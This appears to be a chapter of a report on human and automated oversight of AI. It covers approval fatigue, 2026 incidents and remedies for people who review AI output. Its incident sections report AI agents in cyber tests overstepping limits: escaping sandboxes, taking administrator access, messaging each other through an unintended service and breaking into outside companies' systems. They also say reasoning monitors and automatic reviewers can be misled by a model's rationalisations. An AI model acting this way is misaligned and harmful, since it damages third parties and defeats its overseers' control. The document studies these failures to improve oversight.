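### Why more requests can mean fewer catches

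*Approval fatigue* is the decline in care that comes with many similar requests for approval. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of it. A person judges the first *C* requests perfectly. After that, the chance of catching a bad action falls by 2 percentage points with each further request, until it reaches a minimum of 20%. For the *n*th request, the chance is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

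Suppose *C* is 25, and an agent wants to take 100 actions, of which 10 are bad. A program ranks the actions by risk, sends the riskiest to a person and lets the others go ahead. The 40 actions it ranks riskiest include 8 of the 10 bad ones. Bad actions are equally likely to come early or late among the requests. The numbers of bad actions in this table are invented, and the other numbers follow from Turan's formula.

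| Requests sent to the person | Bad actions among them | Average chance of catching each | Bad actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 riskiest | 5 | 100% | 5.0 |
| The 40 riskiest | 8 | 94% | 7.5 |
| All 100 | 10 | 56% | 5.6 |

A person who reviews all 100 requests sees all ten bad actions but catches about two fewer than if they had reviewed only 40. The 60 extra requests contain only two bad actions, and reviewing them leaves less attention for the 40 that contain the other eight.

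The result depends on the ranking and the order of review. If the program picked 40 actions at random, they would include about four bad ones, and the person would catch only 3.8, so sending all 100 would be better. If the person could review the 40 riskiest actions first, adding the other 60 afterwards would raise the number caught to about 8.1. But an agent asks for permission when it needs to act, so a dangerous request may come after dozens of trivial ones.

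Turan applied the model to 125 actions labelled by hand. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of actions to the person and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to the person let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Turan stresses that this is a simulation. The result follows from assuming that people tire as the model describes. The formula has no term for rest, though someone who answers 100 requests over a week may tire much less than someone who answers them in an afternoon.

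The results from Anthropic's testers partly support the assumption. Their refusal rate fell by more than two-thirds over a long session, but it started at about 17%, while the rate in the model starts at 100%. Even if fewer requests had kept all the testers as alert as they were at the beginning, about five in six would still have approved the dangerous command. Fatigue therefore explains only a small part of what they missed. The rest must have other causes, such as low stakes, unclear requests or an expectation that the agent's commands are safe.

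Companies have begun using automatic reviewers to answer most approval requests, so that users see fewer of them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that only about 7% of chats that use its automatic reviewer interrupt the user at all. In August 2026, Anthropic made its own automatic reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans.

An automatic reviewer does not tire, but like a distant human reviewer, it can lack context. Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. The company left these out partly so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. In an early test on 52 real actions that went beyond an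 agent's instructions, the reviewer approved 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. The user would have known that they had not agreed, but users are not asked about actions the reviewer approves.

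## What happened when people relied on checked AI outputs and expert advice about AI?

In five real-world incidents from 2026, people decided to act on an AI system's output, or on an expert's judgement about an AI system, without knowing a fact that mattered. No published account of these incidents describes an operator who doubted a recommendation and went ahead anyway, as the nurse did in the Septra overdose. The incidents therefore meet the condition about missing facts much more clearly than the condition about doubt.

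### OpenAI's on-call staff and the June alert

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tests whether its models could carry out cyberattacks. It tries to isolate these tests from the internet and its own systems, and switches off some safeguards to find out what the models can do. In July 2026, agents taking these tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident and the warnings its staff had received in the weeks before it.

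In late May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents through an internal software service, and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the same service in ways OpenAI had not intended. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

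The on-call staff were the reviewers here, and whoever was running the test was the operator. The advice had some basis, because tracing the activity to a test made an outside intruder less likely, and a test of hacking ability naturally produces activity that looks like hacking. But the test would have been the source whether or not its agents had stayed within their limits, so finding the source was almost no help in judging whether they had. The unintended use of the software service was much better evidence that something had gone wrong.

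The on-call staff apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before. OpenAI's report says investigators found signs of this on 5 July, after heavy activity had made the service unavailable and set off another alert. OpenAI then took the service offline and withdrew the agents' credentials.

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. According to the report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at that point about the agents' message board or the significance of their communication. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July.

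The decision to resume is a clearer example of missing context than the June advice. A team had seen the messages in May, and the staff who investigated the June alert had seen them too, but the leaders did not know about them when the tests restarted. The FAA's information about MCAS was similarly scattered.

Stopping the test on 27 June might not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that reached the internet in July used a different weakness, which OpenAI had not yet discovered. But OpenAI had trained the research model behind much of the July activity while agents could exchange messages and reach the internet, so ending that period sooner might have changed what the model learned. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

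Stopping the test might still have been worth the cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping would have cost $20,000, that there was a 2% chance of a serious fault, and that a closer investigation would have found such a fault half the time. Stopping would then have been better if the fault could do more than $2 million of harm. An intrusion into another company could plausibly cost that much, but staff who thought the activity was part of a test may never have considered harm to outsiders.

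OpenAI's account of the June decision mentions no objection from anyone, including the people running the test. The May team had seen worrying behaviour, but the account does not connect that team with the June advice.

### An acknowledged alert

In September, an OpenAI agent in training reached the public internet from an environment that should have had no access to it. It sent at least 20 questions to another company's chatbot, including "What is the capital of France?" According to *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, an internal monitoring system alerted a human reviewer, who acknowledged the alert on Slack within three minutes. OpenAI expected the training run to stop automatically, but it continued for more than two hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

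The company was relying on a standing arrangement in which one system would raise an alarm and another would halt the run, rather than on a recommendation in the ordinary sense. The newspaper does not report what the reviewer thought during those two hours, but most likely the reviewer expected the automatic stop to work and did not know it had failed. If so, the reviewer made something close to an omission error, since the monitoring system flagged the agent's escape but apparently nothing alerted the reviewer that the run was still going.

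An acknowledgement can also mislead colleagues, as a sign-off can mislead an operator. It records that somebody has seen the alert, but a colleague may assume that somebody has dealt with the problem. Approval fatigue may also have contributed, but the newspaper does not report how many alerts the reviewer handled.

OpenAI still did better than in July, when it took 11 days to notice suspicious activity after the agents reached the internet. In September, a person responded soon after an alert, and the delay came afterwards. The known harm was also much smaller.

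The only doubts in the newspaper's account came from outside OpenAI, after the event. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety nonprofit called Nightingale, wondered whether OpenAI would fix the underlying problem or apply a quick patch and resume training. This worry about the company's next decision is reasonable, but it isn't evidence about what the reviewer believed during the incident.

### Anthropic's first explanation

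After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Irregular, an outside company, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

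Neither company knew about the open connection until the review in July, although the first of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic was relying on a safeguard that nobody had properly tested. It thinks that carefully checking every route to the internet and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began, once it saw signs that models might have reached the internet. Its account doesn't mention anyone who had previously doubted that the environments were sealed.

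Anthropic also had to explain why the models had attacked real systems. In July, it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, the effort to make models behave as people intend. The models' written reasoning had often described the systems they attacked as part of a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted that the models believed this. Outsiders who wanted to know how safe Claude was had to rely on the company's expert interpretation.

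In September, after closer study, Anthropic withdrew part of that interpretation. It said it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thought that the models had reasoned in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly.

The closer study included experiments on Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident that worried Anthropic most. Researchers edited the evidence the model had received, then restarted it from points partway through the original test. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, clearer evidence that the systems were real should have changed its behavior more.

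In another experiment, researchers showed separate copies of the model individual results from the original test, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system. The evidence was therefore clear enough for the model to recognise, at least when it was not already pursuing a task.

In the July account, Anthropic gave one reason for cautious optimism as the fact that a research model had stopped its attack after recognising that its target was real. In the new experiments, researchers reran that model from different points, and it continued attacking in most of the runs. Anthropic now thinks the original stop may have been luck.

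The September account added to the operational explanation. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if it had isolated the tests from the internet. The explanation had already begun to change in August, when Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blamed two alignment problems as well as a failure of operational security.

Published doubts about the first explanation show disagreement rather than deference. Anthropic acknowledged in July that the distinction between operational and alignment failures was not perfectly sharp, and it criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone, regardless of what the model believed. An outside writer quoted Anthropic's conclusion in *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* and replied that current AI systems often "rationalize" their behaviour.

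Anthropic says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Quick disclosure had some value, since other companies might have been running tests with the same weakness. But Anthropic could have disclosed the facts just as quickly and left open the question of what the models believed.

Anthropic's first search for incidents relied on an AI agent and missed a set of test runs with internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. The runs contained a fourth incident, from January. A later search covered about 481 million records, and Claude examined the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. This search found all four known incidents and no others as severe. That is some evidence that it worked, although Anthropic designed it after learning about those four.

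Anthropic also tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Language models in Liu and Gao's experiments similarly accepted false assurances about code they could have checked themselves.

The monitor caught the other two main incidents. Anthropic's automatic reviewer for Claude Code, which does not see an agent's explanations, would also have blocked two of the three. Withholding explanations should prevent this kind of persuasion, but these results do not show that it makes an AI reviewer more reliable overall.

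### Amazon's outdated wiki

Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week in March 2026. One lasted six hours and prevented customers from checking out, according to *Governing AI Agents*, an article from the Wharton School. Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and attributed it to an engineer who followed "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

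The agent made the recommendation and the engineer acted on it. Wharton does not mention a reviewer or any doubt on the engineer's part, and does not say which outage resulted or how anyone discovered the mistake. The person who last updated the wiki page may have checked it against the system at the time. If so, the incident resembles the invented example of a restart procedure that a committee approved before the payroll database moved. But internal wikis often contain pages that nobody has formally reviewed, so the comparison may overstate how carefully this page was checked.

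The agent may have made the problem harder to notice. A wiki page usually shows its last edit date, and an old date gives an engineer reason to question whether the instructions still apply. An agent summarising the page may leave out the date and give the engineer fluent, specific advice with no sign of its age. Amazon's explanation leaves unclear whether the engineer opened the page, so this is only a plausible account of what happened.

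Wharton's article describes the bad advice as a hallucination (plausible but false AI output) and attributes it to the limits of language models. Amazon's wording fits that interpretation, but it also fits a simpler one, that the page itself was wrong. In that case, a model that understood the page perfectly could still have given bad advice, and so could a new employee who trusted it.

Amazon had an interest in blaming an old page instead of its AI tools. Wharton reports that the company's internal documents described a "trend of incidents" linked to changes made with the help of generative AI. Amazon's explanation of one incident cannot account for that trend, and it is too brief to show whether anyone deferred.

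### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. It said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN that the report was false and that the military had made plans in response to it.

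According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which retells CNN's story, the error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

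The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that the report was "formatted like any other" and that commanders treated it as accurate. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials "dug deeper into the report" (Report.az, *AI-generated report nearly triggered US operation on Chinese ship*, 2026) and found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The military then called off the operation.

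None of these accounts identifies anyone who reviewed the report before it circulated, but its format may have reassured readers as a reviewer's approval would. Military officials are used to trusting documents of this kind, presumably because an analyst has normally weighed the evidence behind them. The chatbot's output looked the same without that work behind it. Commanders apparently did not know that AI had identified the cargo, so they had little reason to treat this report differently from others.

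A boarding team could not have corrected the mistake in time, because it would have seen the cargo only after boarding, when the US might already have provoked a confrontation with China. The nurse in the Septra case, by contrast, could see the suspicious heap of tablets before she gave them to the patient. The evidence about the ship was in documents and databases that a reviewer far from the Middle East could examine, so this was closer to a paper fault than to an on-site fault. A careful review could have caught it before anyone prepared to board.

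The accounts do not mention any doubts before the late check or explain why the officials looked more closely. Somebody may have been suspicious, or such checks may be routine before an armed boarding. Either way, the officials examined the evidence instead of deferring to the report.

CNN relied on unnamed sources and could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the cargo information originated, answered its questions. The outline of the story is still fairly credible, because four people familiar with the episode described the preparations. One of them said that the report "almost started a war", though nobody can know how China would have responded.

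Ynetnews reports that, according to one source, AI had produced false intelligence before. Officials told CNN that staff had no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations. Several veteran intelligence officers said the technology increased the pressure to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts might trust it too readily. Pressure for speed is a plausible cause. Age is a less certain one, because experience has not reliably kept pilots or radiologists from following bad automated advice.

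### Missing facts and unrecorded doubts

The table separates Anthropic's reliance on the test environments from its later explanation of the incidents, because different facts were missing.

| Incident | What the people deciding did not know | Doubt on record before they acted | What ended or corrected the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June and July | That agents had taken control of a service and, later, how much their communication mattered | None in the account of the June decision | An outage and an alert, then the discovery of suspicious activity on 19 July |
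| OpenAI, September | Probably that the automatic stop had failed | None reported | Somebody stopped the run by hand |
| Anthropic's test environments | That the models could reach the internet | None reported | A review after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's July explanation | How the models would behave when researchers changed the evidence | Anthropic's own caveats | Further experiments |
| Amazon | Probably that the wiki was out of date | None reported | Not reported |
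| US military | That a chatbot had misidentified the cargo | None reported | Officials examined the report more closely |

OpenAI's June decision is the closest match to the Septra overdose because it involved a recommendation from people who had checked the situation but missed an important fact. It would match fully if someone running the test had doubted the advice but followed it anyway. Commanders also relied on a document they wrongly thought was sound, but nobody is known to have reviewed it. In the Amazon incident and OpenAI's September incident, there was no clear reviewer's recommendation to defer to.

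The lack of recorded doubts is weak evidence that nobody had any. A person who keeps a doubt to themselves usually leaves no record of it, and a company writing about its own mistake has little incentive to mention an employee's unspoken worries. The nurse's doubts in the Septra case are public because Wachter interviewed her. American accident investigators had the same difficulty with first officers who had not spoken up.

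In some of these incidents, though, the missing fact was the one that would have raised doubts. A commander who does not know that a chatbot identified the cargo has no particular reason to question the identification. The same is true of a reviewer who assumes that a training run has stopped.

Five incidents cannot show how often such mistakes happen. They became public because something went wrong or nearly did, while an engineer who checks an AI agent's advice and finds it out of date rarely makes the news. The incidents also don't show that AI advice is worse than human advice, because none of the accounts compares the two under the same conditions.

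These cases give some indication of which checks found the errors. Anthropic's researchers corrected their account by changing the evidence and watching what the models did. Asking the models what they had believed might only have produced the same account. The officials who stopped the boarding looked into how the analyst had identified the cargo. The report would have passed if they had checked only its format.

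## Which remedies work, for operators and for reviewers?

The officials who halted the boarding of the Chinese ship had time to examine the report, and commanders listened to them. A nurse or an on-call engineer often has less time and influence. Most remedies for operators are therefore meant to make it easier to object or to notice that something is wrong. Remedies for reviewers are meant to supply the missing facts, or at least to show the operator which facts the reviewer lacked.

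### Ways to object

Airlines began teaching *crew resource management* around 1980. It trains the whole crew, including the captain, to share information, divide the work and question one another's decisions. Hospitals later adopted much of it, along with set phrases for people who find it hard to contradict a senior colleague.

Suppose an on-call engineer is about to follow the committee's approved restart procedure when they notice payroll jobs running on the server. The incident lead, who is senior and working from home, wants the restart done now.

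| Method | What it might sound like |
|---|---|
| Crew resource management | The lead, before work starts: "The committee approved this in the spring. If the server looks different now, tell me." |
| Graded phrases | The engineer: "I'm concerned about this restart." If that fails: "I'm uncomfortable going ahead." Finally: "This is a safety issue." |
| Advocacy and inquiry | "I can see payroll jobs running, and the procedure doesn't mention them. Did the committee know about them?" |
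| Two-challenge rule | When the lead answers that the procedure is approved: "Payroll is still running. Who has confirmed that a restart won't interrupt it?" If the reply doesn't settle the matter, the engineer takes it to somebody else. |
| Stop-work authority | "I'm not restarting this until the payroll team replies." |

The graded phrases are known as CUS, for "concerned", "uncomfortable" and "safety issue". They are easy to remember and harder to mistake for small talk than a hint is. But alone they convey only how worried the engineer is, and a lead who trusts the committee may assume the engineer is just nervous. Advocacy and inquiry, which the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2013) describes as staying curious about the other person's point of view, suits a badly informed reviewer better because the engineer's question contains the fact that the committee lacked.

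In IHI's *Video Transcript: The Two Challenge Rule*, the anaesthetist Oren Guttman traces the rule to an army aviation manual. A crew member who sees a colleague do something unsafe points it out twice and, if there is no response, may take over that colleague's duties. This would have suited the first officers whose captains pretended to be incapacitated, but it would have been less useful at Tenerife, where the captain answered his flight engineer at once and was wrong. A better test for that situation is in *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule* from AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, which says staff should challenge a colleague when the answer to their first question does not ease their concern about harm to the patient.

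Operators carrying out a reviewed recommendation usually only need to be able to wait. They seldom need to take over anything, because the engineer is already at the keyboard, and the nurse in the Septra case was already holding the tablets.

*Stop-work authority* is a standing rule that anyone may halt a job they think is dangerous, without asking permission and without being punished if they turn out to be wrong. Guttman describes a hospital version in which anyone can call a "hard stop" when life or limb is at risk.

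People may not use the authority they have, as first officers' reluctance to call for a go-around showed. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025), describes a similar reluctance among people who oversee automated decisions. They may choose not to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct.

### Does training make people speak up?

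Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught anaesthesia trainees the two-challenge rule in a debriefing between two simulated cases. The trainees challenged senior doctors more often and more effectively in the second case than in the first. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from guessing what the exercise was about.

*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016) compared a trained group with an untrained one and found no benefit from the training. Of 71 practising anaesthetists from five Boston institutions, 35 took a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before a simulated emergency, and 36 took it afterwards. The emergency gave them reasons to challenge a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist, and the two groups did not differ significantly in any of the three cases. A study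 of this size could easily miss a rise in speaking up from 50% to 65%, for example, but would probably have detected a large effect.

The hurdles the anaesthetists mentioned most often included respect for experience, fear of repercussions, and uncertainty about whether there was a problem. That uncertainty suggests why a workshop might fail, because learning how to phrase an objection does not make anyone surer that a dose is wrong.

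Other results are more encouraging. *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) found that trainees taught specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than trainees given general teamwork training. *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up* (Chen, Wu and Kang, 2023) reviewed 11 studies and found that training significantly improved how nurses spoke up, but not their attitudes or confidence. Perhaps nurses can learn the behaviour without becoming more confident. They may also have been repeating in a simulation what they had just been taught, which is weak evidence of how they would act on a night shift months later.

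*A multi-institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up* followed people for longer. It involved second-year respiratory therapy students at two colleges in Alberta, Canada. All of them learned the CUS phrases in class, and a randomly chosen group also practised in an online simulation. About two weeks later, each student met an actor playing a senior anaesthetist who kept trying to insert a breathing tube while the patient got worse. He ignored objections, then said he was responsible for what happened. To succeed, a student had to challenge him explicitly three times. Of the 23 students with the extra practice, 18 succeeded (78%), compared with 19 of the other 27 (70%). The difference was not significant.

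The difference between the colleges was much larger. Nineteen of 20 students succeeded at one and 18 of 30 at the other. The researchers learned that an instructor at the more successful college had emphasised speaking up from the start of the programme. They treat this as an anecdote, and the colleges may have differed in other ways. Still, years of encouragement from a respected teacher would more plausibly cause lasting change than an hour at a screen.

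Thirty-four of the students returned about six months after the online simulation. This time, a doctor broke sterile technique three times while inserting a line into an artery, the last time by taking the line out of a rubbish bin. Nineteen students challenged him successfully, but only three of the 34 used any of the CUS phrases. Several who kept quiet had looked straight at the doctor as he made the mistakes, but insisted in the debriefing that they had not noticed them. Almost all of them knew why his actions were wrong once somebody described what he had done. Training in speaking up could not have helped these students, because they had not suspected that anything was wrong.

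Making superiors friendlier may not be enough either. In *Power and conflict* (Friedman, Hayter and Everett, 2015), an actor played a senior anaesthetist who made wrong decisions and behaved either hierarchically or inclusively. Trainees were not significantly more likely to speak up to the inclusive one. But a single simulated meeting is a weak test, because people learn over months how a particular boss reacts to bad news.

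Giving operators someone else to ask looks more promising. Nearly all of Rank and Jacobson's nurses, who could consult colleagues, refused to give the overdose, and the Boston anaesthetists listed a second opinion among the things that helped them speak up. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* describes a hospital that simplified how nursing staff escalate concerns. The project's leaders think communication training is not enough by itself and that the new pathway works, but their evidence is a voluntary survey, which staff who liked the pathway may have been more likely to answer.

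### The price of stopping

Any method that produces more objections will also produce more mistaken ones. In the earlier invented example, about 11 of every 100 doubts pointed to a fault that only someone on site could see. Suppose that halting a job takes 30 minutes and always reveals such a fault if there is one. Operators who stopped for all 100 doubts would find all 11 faults, but the stops would take 50 hours.

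Suppose instead that they first spend two minutes describing what they have seen and asking about it, and that the answer correctly settles 80 of the 89 mistaken doubts. They then stop only 20 times. The total time spent falls to about 13 hours, and they still find every fault.

This saving depends on good answers. If three of the 11 operators who have found a real fault ask someone who wrongly reassures them, asking first saves about 38 hours but lets three faults through. Asking first is then better only if each fault does less harm than about 13 hours of lost work. A botched restart might do less harm than that, but a child's seizure would not. A nurse should therefore need a better answer than an engineer does before going ahead, and neither should accept "it's approved" as an answer.

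Managers also have to tolerate mistaken stops. If they forgive operators only when a stop turns out to be right, operators will wait until they are certain, and by then the tablets may be gone. Operators would still face Dekker's double bind, which the rule was supposed to end.

### Changing how people see AI advice

Speaking-up training depends on a person having a doubt to raise. Several software changes are meant to help people form doubts before they accept an AI system's answer.

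One remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice, which researchers call *cognitive forcing*. A nurse, for example, might work out the dose before seeing the AI's figure. Jain and colleagues cite research in which this step alone reduced over-reliance. But some of the players in Klingbeil's game and some of Rosbach's pathologists formed their own judgement first and still followed the AI's advice. Deciding first also takes time, and someone who has committed to a wrong answer may defend it against good advice.

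Another remedy is to show the evidence without a verdict. In Jain's fact-checking study, this reduced the harm from wrong advice but also lost some of the benefit of correct advice. If these effects held at other levels of AI accuracy, showing the verdict would be better than hiding it only when the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. The AI was below that level on the difficult sentences but well above it on the full set. A designer could therefore show verdicts on easy questions and hide them on hard ones, if the software can tell which are which. Hiding them may still make people too sceptical, as happened in *To Believe or Not To Believe*.

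*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use evidence when they also see a verdict. In the experiment, 208 people recruited online saw a series of claims, each with an AI system's verdict, the system's level of certainty and two source documents they could open. Some also saw an explanation. In every group, people overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, although they used them less when they had an explanation. People may find evidence useful without making better decisions, however. The experiment also could not test the effect of removing the verdict, because everyone saw one.

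The study's first three trial sessions may be more useful to anyone who builds an approval screen. The researchers asked people whether each claim was true, and people read the documents closely and tended to ignore the AI. The researchers wanted them to engage with the AI, so they set a time limit and changed the choice to "Use AI prediction" or "Do more research". Three sessions prove very little, but most approval screens also ask people whether to accept what the AI proposes. A screen that asked a developer "Which files will this command delete?" might get more attention than one that asked for permission to run it.

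People may not open linked evidence. Warren and colleagues describe earlier research in which listing sources with answers reduced over-reliance, even though participants opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers had chosen reliable sources, so just seeing them listed may have helped people in a way that seeing unreliable ones would not. Evidence can also have the same flaw as the advice. A link to Amazon's outdated wiki page would have helped the engineer only if the page showed how old it was or the engineer compared it with the live system.

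### Warnings and planted errors

A warning is the easiest remedy to apply, and it seems to help a little. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked students to classify invented tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or light cells. An AI system advised them on 60 samples and was wrong about ten, all with the same 40:60 mix of cells. The students then classified 25 samples without the AI.

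The first experiment compared 64 students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 52 who had read that 80% were correct, and 59 who had read neither. The researchers measured errors on the 40:60 samples in three blocks of five. Students told about the errors made significantly fewer errors than uninformed students in the second block, but not in the first block or after the AI was gone. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy. Their data support this only weakly, because the two informed groups did not differ significantly in any block.

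The uninformed students estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, which was closer to the true rate of 17% than the other groups' estimates, but they still followed its bad advice the most. As in Skitka's flight experiment, knowing roughly how often a machine fails did not stop people from following it when it was wrong.

In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning about AI errors and biases made participants less likely to adopt the AI's bias. A third experiment, with 243 people, added a group that worked without AI. The warning again gave some protection, but people who worked with the AI still made more errors than those who worked without it. ChatGPT's standard notice, however, had made no difference to medical students.

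A general warning applies equally to good and bad advice, so it cannot help people tell them apart. Vicente and Matute describe earlier work by Kim and Song in which people accepted fewer of an AI's recommendations after being told its accuracy, whether as an 80% success rate or a 20% error rate. Lower acceptance is an improvement only if most of the rejected advice is wrong. The main measure in Vicente and Matute's first experiment covered only samples the AI got wrong, so it could not show whether the warned students also rejected good advice.

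EDPS recommends confidence scores, which at least vary from one answer to the next. However, low scores were not enough to protect some participants in Jain's study.

Organisations can also plant known errors among the items that people approve, much as airport security software projects images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. Anthropic's test with the dangerous command used one planted error per person. With 1,053 testers, that was enough to measure the group well, and the true refusal rate was probably between 12% and 16%. Measuring one approver takes many more planted errors, since someone who catches 10 of 20 might have a true catch rate from about 27% to 73%.

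Anthropic used the planted command only to measure care, but Cymek's experiments with individual feedback give some reason to expect that planting errors could also improve it. Planted errors would make such feedback possible in jobs where real mistakes seldom come to light. They would also make errors more common, so looking for them would seem more worthwhile. However, planted errors must be harmless and resemble real ones. An organisation can easily put a wrong dose in an order or a destructive command in a queue. Faking a database that has moved to another server is much harder, so approvers could score well on planted errors in written requests and remain just as poor at noticing faults on site.

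### Sign-offs that state their limits

An operator usually has to guess what a reviewer looked at. In the earlier example, the engineer could only guess whether the committee knew what was running on the server, which left its approval with a likelihood ratio of 0.28 for the payroll problem. A note on the procedure could replace that guess:

*Checked: the order of the commands, on the server as configured on 3 April. Not checked: other services on the machine. Ask for a new review if another team starts using it.*

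The engineer would now know that the approval was no evidence against the payroll problem, because its ratio for that problem was 1. A statement of scope can also make deference more reasonable. If the note recorded that the committee had checked the other services that morning, the ratio would be 0.1, and the engineer could go ahead with more confidence.

METR, which evaluates AI, published a sign-off in May 2026 that states what it did not cover. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assesses Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR states that it did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons or judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold some evidence from the public, and that it saw only summaries of certain conversations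 with staff. It also did not look deeply into Anthropic's claim that automated AI research would be an early sign of automation in other fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A laboratory worried about the model's knowledge of chemistry can therefore see that it needs another source of reassurance.

METR also judged the conclusion separately from the argument for it. It agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to show this. It relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field during months of public use. A sign-off that recorded only METR's agreement would have made the report look stronger than METR thought it was.

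Anthropic's argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest option was a chance of less than 50%, which could mean 1% or 49%. Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic questioned them further, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR learned this from correspondence with Anthropic, and a reader with only the public report could not have found it.

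METR wrote two versions of its review, one assessing the report as received and the other accounting for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Approving a text that does not exist yet is risky for the same reason that approving a server's future configuration would be. METR (2026) addresses this risk openly by recommending the original version and promising another review if the published corrections differ in a way that affects its opinion.

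Readers can still take a limited review for a broad one. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had to explain that people should not regard it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude in its early work with their makers. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, had no right or duty to disclose what it found, and lacked the access that a proper audit needs. Operators also might not read a scope statement. Developers who click through permission requests may skip it, so they would be more likely to read a short note beside the approval button than an appendix.

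### Reviewers inside the company

A scope statement shows where the facts are missing, but a reviewer needs access to the work to fill the gaps. In METR's May review, Anthropic chose which private documents to share. It also had the right to veto publication, but it did not do so and made no redactions. Readers cannot see reviews that a company has blocked, but Anthropic reduced that problem by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so readers could have noticed if it never appeared.

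On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had brought six METR employees into the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have office space, company hardware and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk staff. They can publish without prior approval. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they may not see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, usually, the design of the models. Anthropic can remove passages on these subjects, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access for Anthropic's outside evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, need permission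 to publish.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners work for a public authority that can order changes, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

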